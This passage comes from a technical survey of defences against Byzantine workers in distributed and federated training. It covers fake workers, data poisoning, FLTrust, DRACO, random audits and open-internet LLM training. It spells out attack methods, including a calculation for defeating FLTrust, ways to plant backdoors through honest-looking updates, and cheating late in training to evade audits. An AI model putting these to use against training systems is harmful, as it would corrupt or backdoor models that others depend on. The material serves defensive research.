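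*Fake or Compromised?* (Mozaffari, Choudhary and Houmansadr, 2024), which shares an author with *Back to the Drawing Board*, treats the two positions as descriptions of different systems. It accepts that Gboard and Apple's Siri can exclude large numbers of fake workers, but services built on third-party software may not be able to, and a model trained on the users of a social network could include many fake accounts. It also proposes a mixed attack, in which the attacker takes over a few real devices, trains an image generator on their data and uses the generated images to make many fake workers more effective. The more recent *XFED* agrees that fake workers are cheap to run but notes that systems can limit their use by verifying participants.

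A realistic value of f depends on how well the operator can check that each worker is a separate, genuine device. If an app has strong checks and a billion users, an attacker could plausibly control less than 0.1% of workers. In an open system with free registration, there is no comparable reason to expect even a majority of workers to be honest.

### Attackers who control only data

An attacker that cannot break into a device may still supply it with false training data, and the device then computes its gradient correctly from that data. Any such attack is also a possible Byzantine attack, because a Byzantine worker could train on the same data. The server's protection from attackers who can only change data depends on whether false data can also reproduce any Byzantine attack.

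Restricting an attacker to changing the training data gives no protection in the simplest models. With the earlier loss (x − a)²/2, whose gradient is x − a, an attacker who wants to send −10 when x is 0 only has to supply data with a = 10. Shejwalkar and colleagues give an example in which the restriction does limit the attacker. The function max(x, y) has a slope of either 0 or 1 with respect to each input, so no data can produce a slope of −10, while an attacker who controls the vector can send any number.

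*An Equivalence Between Data Poisoning and Byzantine Gradient Attacks* proves that attackers can turn any gradient attack into data poisoning in personalised systems with a PAC (probably approximately correct) guarantee. In a personalised system, each user has their own model and also shares in a common one. The guarantee here means that a user who provides enough honest data very probably gets a model close to the right one. *Data Quality in Edge Machine Learning* (2024) explains how the proof constructs the poisoned data. The attacker chooses a target model, generates random inputs and labels them with that model's answers. Because the system is good at learning from data, it learns the attacker's model. Tests on linear regression and classification confirmed that the attack works.

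The example with slopes is consistent with this theorem, because the attacker only needs training to reach the result that the gradient attack would have achieved, and does not have to reproduce any particular vector in a single round. But that may take a large dataset, and an operator can limit how much data each worker uses. In Shejwalkar and colleagues' experiments on FEMNIST and CIFAR-10, mislabelled data had a negligible effect with up to 1% of workers compromised, even when each compromised worker used 1,000 times the average amount of data. They did not test data constructed to imitate a gradient attack.

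Bareilles and colleagues cite work from 2025 that uses poisoned data to induce a malicious gradient. They stress that this makes the problem relevant even to training on a single machine, where no worker sends gradients to a server. They also cite a 2025 finding that poisoning a large language model takes a near-constant number of samples. If the same number is enough for a dataset ten times as large, the attacker needs to poison only a tenth of the share of the data. A small percentage would then be less reassuring in a large system than the federated learning experiments suggest. However, the finding concerns poisoned samples and does not determine how many Byzantine workers a robust aggregation rule can withstand.

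### When most workers are Byzantine

The proof that no rule can tolerate n/2 Byzantine workers assumes that the server must return a single answer. If half the workers send a and half send b, a server that may return both will include the honest value. List-decodable learning takes this idea from error-correcting codes. The algorithm returns a short list of candidates, at least one of which should be good.

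Liu, Shan and colleagues, in *LiD-FL*, presented at the AI conference AAAI in 2025, applied it to federated learning, with Sybil attacks as a reason to expect a dishonest majority. Let γ be the share of honest workers, or a lower bound on it. The server keeps a list of q models, where q is at least 1/γ, and in each round does the following:

1. It picks one model from the list and one worker, both at random, and sends the model to the worker.
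2. The worker trains the model on its own data and returns an update. The server adds the updated model to the list, which now has q + 1 models.
3. The server sends the whole list to all workers, and each votes for one model. Honest workers vote for the one with the lowest loss on their own validation data.
4. The server deletes the model with the fewest votes.

If 20 of 51 workers are honest, 1/γ is 2.55, so the server keeps three models and holds each vote among four. The model with the fewest votes can have at most 12, since 4 × 13 is more than 51. A model that all 20 honest workers vote for therefore survives, however the other 31 vote.

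The guarantee makes training slower, because progress is assured only in rounds when the server picks both the best model and an honest worker. In the example this happens with probability 1/3 × 20/51, or about once in eight rounds. The convergence theorem also requires a strongly convex cost function and honest workers whose data come from the same distribution. Each worker must be able to estimate a model's loss reliably, which in the example means accurately at least 89% of the time. Workers with different data might prefer different models and split their votes, and Liu and colleagues leave that case to future work.

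They tested the method with 35 workers, 21 of them Byzantine. On a sample of FEMNIST with a convolutional network, it reached 71% to 73% accuracy under all six attacks when the attackers voted for the worst model. The median, the geometric median, norm-bounding and plain averaging each fell to 1% or less under at least one attack, as expected with a Byzantine majority. Norm-bounding did better than the new method against random noise, at 78%. When the attackers instead spread their votes at random over all models except the best one, the new method's accuracy dropped to 60% under the "A Little Is Enough" attack.

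These figures are for the best model on the final list, which Liu and colleagues identified by averaging test results from all the workers. In a real system, Byzantine workers could report false results, so the server could not safely choose a model this way. Instead, each honest worker would test the models on its own data and keep the one that performs best.

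## Trusted data and repeated computation

A server that receives only the workers' vectors cannot tolerate half of the workers being Byzantine. It may be able to if it can also compare those vectors with its own clean data, or have a second machine repeat a worker's calculation. Some of these methods don't require an honest majority and others don't require a limit on gradient noise, but each relies on an assumption of its own.

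### A reference gradient from clean data

Cao, Fang and colleagues (2020), in *FLTrust*, give the server a small "root" dataset that contains no poisoned examples. It held 100 examples in most of their experiments, few enough for a company's employees to collect and label by hand. In each round the server does the following:

1. It computes its own gradient g₀ on the root dataset.
2. It gives each worker a trust score cᵢ, the cosine of the angle between Vᵢ and g₀. If the cosine is negative, the score is zero.
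3. It rescales every vector to the length of g₀ and averages the results, weighted by the scores:

F = [ Σ cᵢ · (‖g₀‖/‖Vᵢ‖) · Vᵢ ] / Σ cᵢ

Suppose that g₀ is (1, 0) and that two honest workers send (0.8, 0.6) and (0.6, −0.8). Their scores are 0.8 and 0.6, and the output is (0.71, 0). If a Byzantine worker then sends (600, 800), the server shortens the vector to (0.6, 0.8), gives it a score of 0.6 and returns (0.68, 0.24). A vector pointing away from g₀ would have no effect.

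FLTrust assumes that the root dataset is clean and resembles the workers' data, instead of assuming that most workers are honest. The table gives error rates on CIFAR-10 with 20 of 100 workers Byzantine. The last column shows how often a backdoor worked.

| Rule | No attack | Attack designed for the trimmed mean | Attack designed for FLTrust | Backdoor success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 16% | 81% | 90% | 100% |
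| Krum | 54% | 51% | 58% | 7% |
| Trimmed mean | 24% | 72% | 69% | 96% |
| Median | 25% | 75% | 82% | 96% |
| FLTrust | 18% | 20% | 20% | 2% |

FLTrust still benefits from the workers' data. On MNIST, a model trained on the root dataset alone had an error rate of 21%, compared with 5% for FLTrust.

The attack designed for FLTrust puts FLTrust's formula into Fang and colleagues' optimisation problem and assumes that the attacker knows g₀ and every honest vector. It searches for improvements by trying only 100 random changes to each malicious vector, which has more than 100,000 dimensions, so it may fall far short of the worst possible attack. Cao and colleagues acknowledge that stronger attacks may exist.

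A short calculation suggests how a stronger attack could work. Suppose that the true gradient has length 1, and that the noise in g₀ and in each honest vector has length 3 and points in unrelated directions. An honest vector then has a cosine of only 0.1 with g₀, because the two share only the true gradient. An attacker who copies the noise in g₀ and reverses the true gradient gets a cosine of 0.8. With 20 attackers among 100 workers, the attackers' scores add up to 16 and the honest workers' to 8, so the model moves against the true gradient. If the noise were only as long as the gradient, attackers would need to make up about 70% of the workers to achieve this. The server can make this attack harder by keeping g₀ secret.

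Cao and colleagues also state a theorem that, for strongly convex losses, training ends within a fixed distance of the best model no matter how many workers are Byzantine. This cannot hold as stated. If every worker is Byzantine and sends a vector almost at right angles to g₀, every score is tiny, but dividing by the sum of the scores restores the vectors' full weight. The model then moves sideways in every round and never approaches the minimum. In the experiments, FLTrust withstood the adaptive attack with roughly 40% to 60% of workers Byzantine, depending on the dataset, although one passage of the paper gives 90% for MNIST.

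### Unrepresentative reference data

Cao and colleagues tested poor root datasets by drawing increasingly large shares of them from a single class. With ten classes, an even mix has 10% from each.

| Error rate, by share of root data from one class | 10% | 20% | 40% | 60% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, no attack | 5% | 5% | 6% | 8% | 11% |
| MNIST, attack designed for FLTrust | 6% | 7% | 8% | 13% | 90% |
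| CIFAR-10, no attack | 18% | 18% | 18% | 21% | 90% |
| CIFAR-10, attack designed for FLTrust | 20% | 20% | 27% | 68% | 90% |

FLTrust tolerates a moderate class skew in its trusted data. MNIST training still worked when one class made up 60% of the trusted images, leaving 40 images for the other nine classes. CIFAR-10 training failed at 80%, even without attackers.

The root dataset also affects whose updates count. In the phone keyboard example, the 12 workers whose users write in a less common language can earn trust if the root dataset includes that language. Otherwise, their updates may get almost no weight, even when nobody attacks.

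*Divergence-Based Adaptive Aggregation for Byzantine Robust Federated Learning* (Xiao, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) also takes a reference direction from a vetted root dataset, but it turns each update towards that direction instead of only lowering the update's weight. The paper reports better resilience than FLTrust when data are very uneven and many workers are malicious. A biased root dataset could do more harm with this method, since it would turn every honest update in the same wrong direction.

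### Selecting updates by their effect on the loss

The server can try out each update and measure how it changes the loss on clean data, instead of comparing directions. *Zeno* (2018) averages the n − f updates that score best on a small validation set. This removes the need for an honest majority, but the server still has to choose f.

Molodtsov, Medyakov and colleagues, in *Bant*, presented at AAAI in 2026, do not need to know f. In each round their server takes a trial step along each worker's vector and records how much the loss on its own trial data falls, counting any increase as zero. It then updates the worker's weight:

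new weight = (1 − β) · old weight + β · (this worker's drop) / (sum of all workers' drops)

The server adds up the vectors with these weights, leaving out any that raised the trial loss. Keeping part of the old weight protects honest workers who draw an unlucky mini-batch.

In the running example, suppose the trial loss is x²/2, the parameter x is 1 and the learning rate is 0.1. A step along 1.4 lowers the loss by 0.130, and a step along 0.7 lowers it by 0.068. A step along −10 raises it by 1.5. With β = 1, the output is 1.07, close to the honest average of 1.02.

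The convergence theorem requires only one honest worker in each round, and the set of honest workers can change between rounds. Progress is slower when few workers are honest, because the error bound is that of ordinary SGD with an extra factor of n, the total number of workers, divided by the number of honest ones. This factor is 1.3 for 39 honest workers out of 51 and 51 for a single one. Part of the error never vanishes. One component of it depends on how much the workers' data differ, and the other shrinks roughly in inverse proportion to the size of the trial dataset. The theorem also assumes a convex trial loss. For neural networks, Molodtsov and colleagues propose a second version, in which the server directly searches for the weights that minimise the trial loss.

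They also report a mistake in the convergence proof of *Zeno*. The proof treats the validation sample as independent of the updated model, although the server used that sample to choose the update.

Loss-based tests can miss backdoors, because an update can lower the trial loss and still plant one. The server would detect the backdoor only if its trial data contained the trigger.

### Giving the same data to several workers

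If the server assigns the training data, it can have several workers compute the same gradient, so that honest answers match exactly. *DRACO* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2018) assigns each gradient to 2f + 1 workers, as in classical replication.

Suppose up to f = 2 of 50 workers are Byzantine. The server splits the workers into ten groups of five and the batch into ten parts, one per group. Every worker in a group computes the sum of the gradients for that group's part. The server takes the majority answer from each group and adds up the ten results. Groups of four would be too small, because two false answers could tie with two correct ones. Chen and colleagues prove that any scheme that always recovers the exact sum needs at least 2f + 1 copies of each gradient on average.

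Each worker therefore does five times as much computation, and 50 workers do only as much useful work as ten would in ordinary training. With f = 12, each gradient needs 25 copies, so 51 workers do the work of about two. Adding workers hardly helps if the Byzantine share stays the same, because f grows with n. If 10% of workers are Byzantine, a system of any size does the work of fewer than five workers.

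In return, the model is identical to one trained without attackers. The majority vote rejects a shift of one standard deviation, which defeats Krum, as well as much larger shifts. DRACO still requires an honest majority, since 2f + 1 copies need 2f + 1 workers, but it does not require a limit on the noise in the gradients. Honest machines given the same data must also return exactly the same numbers, which the hardware studies achieved only by forcing the computation to be deterministic.

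A second version does not require equal groups of workers. It arranges the gradients in a circle, and each worker computes 2f + 1 neighbouring gradients and sends a single weighted sum of them. The server uses the known weights to work out which sums are wrong and to recover the total from the rest.

Chen and colleagues timed DRACO on 45 machines, five of them Byzantine, with a large image network called ResNet-152. A round took about 30 seconds with plain averaging, 68 with voting and 254 with the geometric median. Voting raised the computing time from 1.6 to 20.8 seconds, but sending the vectors took longer than that in every case, so the whole round slowed by a much smaller factor. The geometric median is easy to beat on speed, because the server spent 212 seconds per round calculating it. A coordinate-wise median would probably have been much faster.

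Federated learning rules out this approach, because the data may not leave the device and no other device can then check the gradient.

### Random audits

Checking a small random sample of the work is much cheaper than repeating all of it. Gorbunov, Borzunov and colleagues (2021), in *Secure Distributed Training at Scale*, designed such a system for volunteers who train a model together without a trusted server. In each round they do the following:

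1. A public random seed determines each worker's mini-batch, so anyone can recompute any worker's gradient.
2. Each worker publishes a hash of its gradient, a short fingerprint that would change if any number in the gradient changed.
3. The workers combine their gradients by centred clipping, with each worker handling one slice of the vector.
4. A joint random draw selects m validators and m workers to check. Each validator recomputes one worker's gradient and compares the hashes.
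5. If a validator reports a mismatch, all the workers repeat the calculation. They ban the cheat, or the validator if the accusation was false.

Each worker must commit to a gradient before it can know whether anyone will check it. A worker could also report a false result for the slice it combines. To prevent this, each worker publishes one number per slice, calculated from its clipped offset and a random direction. The workers' numbers for a slice add up to zero only if the slice is correct.

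An audit exposes a cheat only if the draw selects that worker and the validator is honest. For one round of cheating, the probability is

p = (m/n) · (n − f)/(n − 1),

and after K such rounds the chance of at least one successful audit is 1 − (1 − p)ᴷ. With 51 workers, 12 of them Byzantine, and two validators, p is about 3.1%. Over 1,000 rounds this gives the following chances:

| Share of rounds in which the worker cheats | Rounds of cheating | Chance of exposure |
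|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10 | 27% |
| 5% | 50 | 79% |
| 10% | 100 | 96% |
| 50% | 500 | over 99.99% |

A Byzantine worker that cheats less often only delays its ban. On average, it can send about 33 false gradients before an honest validator exposes it, however long training lasts, and clipping limits the harm from each one. The method of Gorbunov and colleagues therefore has better convergence rates than worker momentum. The number of extra rounds that Byzantine workers add to reach a gradient of length ε grows as 1/ε² instead of 1/ε⁴, so for small enough ε it is negligible next to the number of rounds that training needs anyway.

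Gorbunov and colleagues trained ResNet-18, another image network, on CIFAR-10 with 16 workers, seven of them Byzantine. The attackers behaved honestly for 1,000 steps and then cheated at every step. The honest workers usually banned all seven within 150 steps of the first attack. By the formula above, updated after each ban, one validator would need about 37 steps on average to get all seven banned. With strong clipping, one validator was enough against every attack except "A Little Is Enough", which required two. Validators do not compute their own gradients for the next step, so two of them use an eighth of the computing power. Without attackers, strong clipping lowered the final accuracy by 0.6 percentage points.

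They also pretrained a language model, ALBERT-large, with seven of 16 machines malicious. Some attacks raised the loss sharply, but the model recovered in much less time than it would have taken to reach the same loss from scratch. They left "A Little Is Enough" and inner product manipulation out of this test because the attackers would have needed an extra round of communication in every step.

Audits are weakest at the end of training. A worker that cheats only in the last ten rounds goes undetected 73% of the time, and the model has no time to recover. The CIFAR-10 results include at least 2,000 steps after the last ban, so they do not cover this case. Recomputing every gradient in the final rounds would remove this weakness and add little computation.

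Like DRACO, the system assumes public training data, an honest majority and exactly reproducible results, so a volunteer whose graphics processor rounds numbers differently could be mistaken for a cheat. Gorbunov and colleagues suggest admitting newcomers only after they have computed correct gradients for many consecutive rounds without influencing the model. An attacker who wants many identities then has to supply the computing power for each one.

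### Training language models over the open internet

Recent projects that accept computing power from strangers rely heavily on loss-based tests and partial checks. *Incentivizing Permissionless Distributed Learning of LLMs* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2025) describes Gauntlet, which runs on the Bittensor blockchain and lets anyone register with any hardware. Participants train locally and send pseudo-gradients, the total change in their model since the last exchange. Gauntlet first filters out participants who are offline, unreliable or out of step with the shared model. It then measures the loss before and after applying individual contributions, keeps a long-term rating for each participant and pays them in tokens according to the value of their work.

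*Covenant-72B* (2026) reports using Gauntlet to train a model with 72 billion parameters. In each round, a validator tests only some of the participants, on a small amount of data, and selects the contributors. To detect participants who skip the work or copy it, the validator compares how much an update lowers the loss on the participant's assigned data and on other data. The loss should fall more on the assigned data if the participant trained on it.

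The system also scales contributions relative to their median length, so that one enormous update cannot dominate. Scaling alone gives weak protection. In the running example, the median length is 1.1, and shortening both −10s to −1.1 changes the plain mean from −2.13 to 0.41, which has the right sign but is less than half the honest average. The system depends on the validator's selection for the remaining protection, so participants must trust the validator and its test data instead of an honest majority.

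Payment discourages people who want tokens without doing the work. It has less effect on an attacker who would gain more from a backdoor than from the tokens. Such an attacker could train properly, earn a good rating and add the backdoor to useful updates.

*INTELLECT-2* (2025) describes a reasoning model trained by reinforcement learning. Decentralised workers supplied most of the computing power, and they sent text instead of gradients. They used the current model to generate reasoning traces, which separate validators checked before the training machines used them. The check, called TOPLOC, uses a locality-sensitive hash, a fingerprint that stays similar when its input changes only slightly. Small rounding differences between machines should therefore not cause a rejection, as they could with exact matching. According to the report, checking a trace is significantly faster than generating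 it.

The Gauntlet run produced a 1.2-billion-parameter model that Lidin and colleagues call competitive for the number of training steps. This shows that open participation can work in practice. It is weaker evidence of security than an experiment with known attackers, because we can't tell from a good final model how many participants cheated, how skilfully, or whether one of them planted a backdoor.

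Other protections are still closer to plans. In *Incentivised Orchestrated Training Architecture (IOTA)*, a technical primer for another Bittensor system, Quinque, Aboudib and colleagues (2025) claim that their design tolerates unreliable devices in adversarial settings and aligns participants' interests through token payments. Different machines hold different layers of the model and pass intermediate results to one another, so a Byzantine machine can corrupt the calculation before there is a gradient to aggregate. A robust aggregation rule alone would not prevent this.
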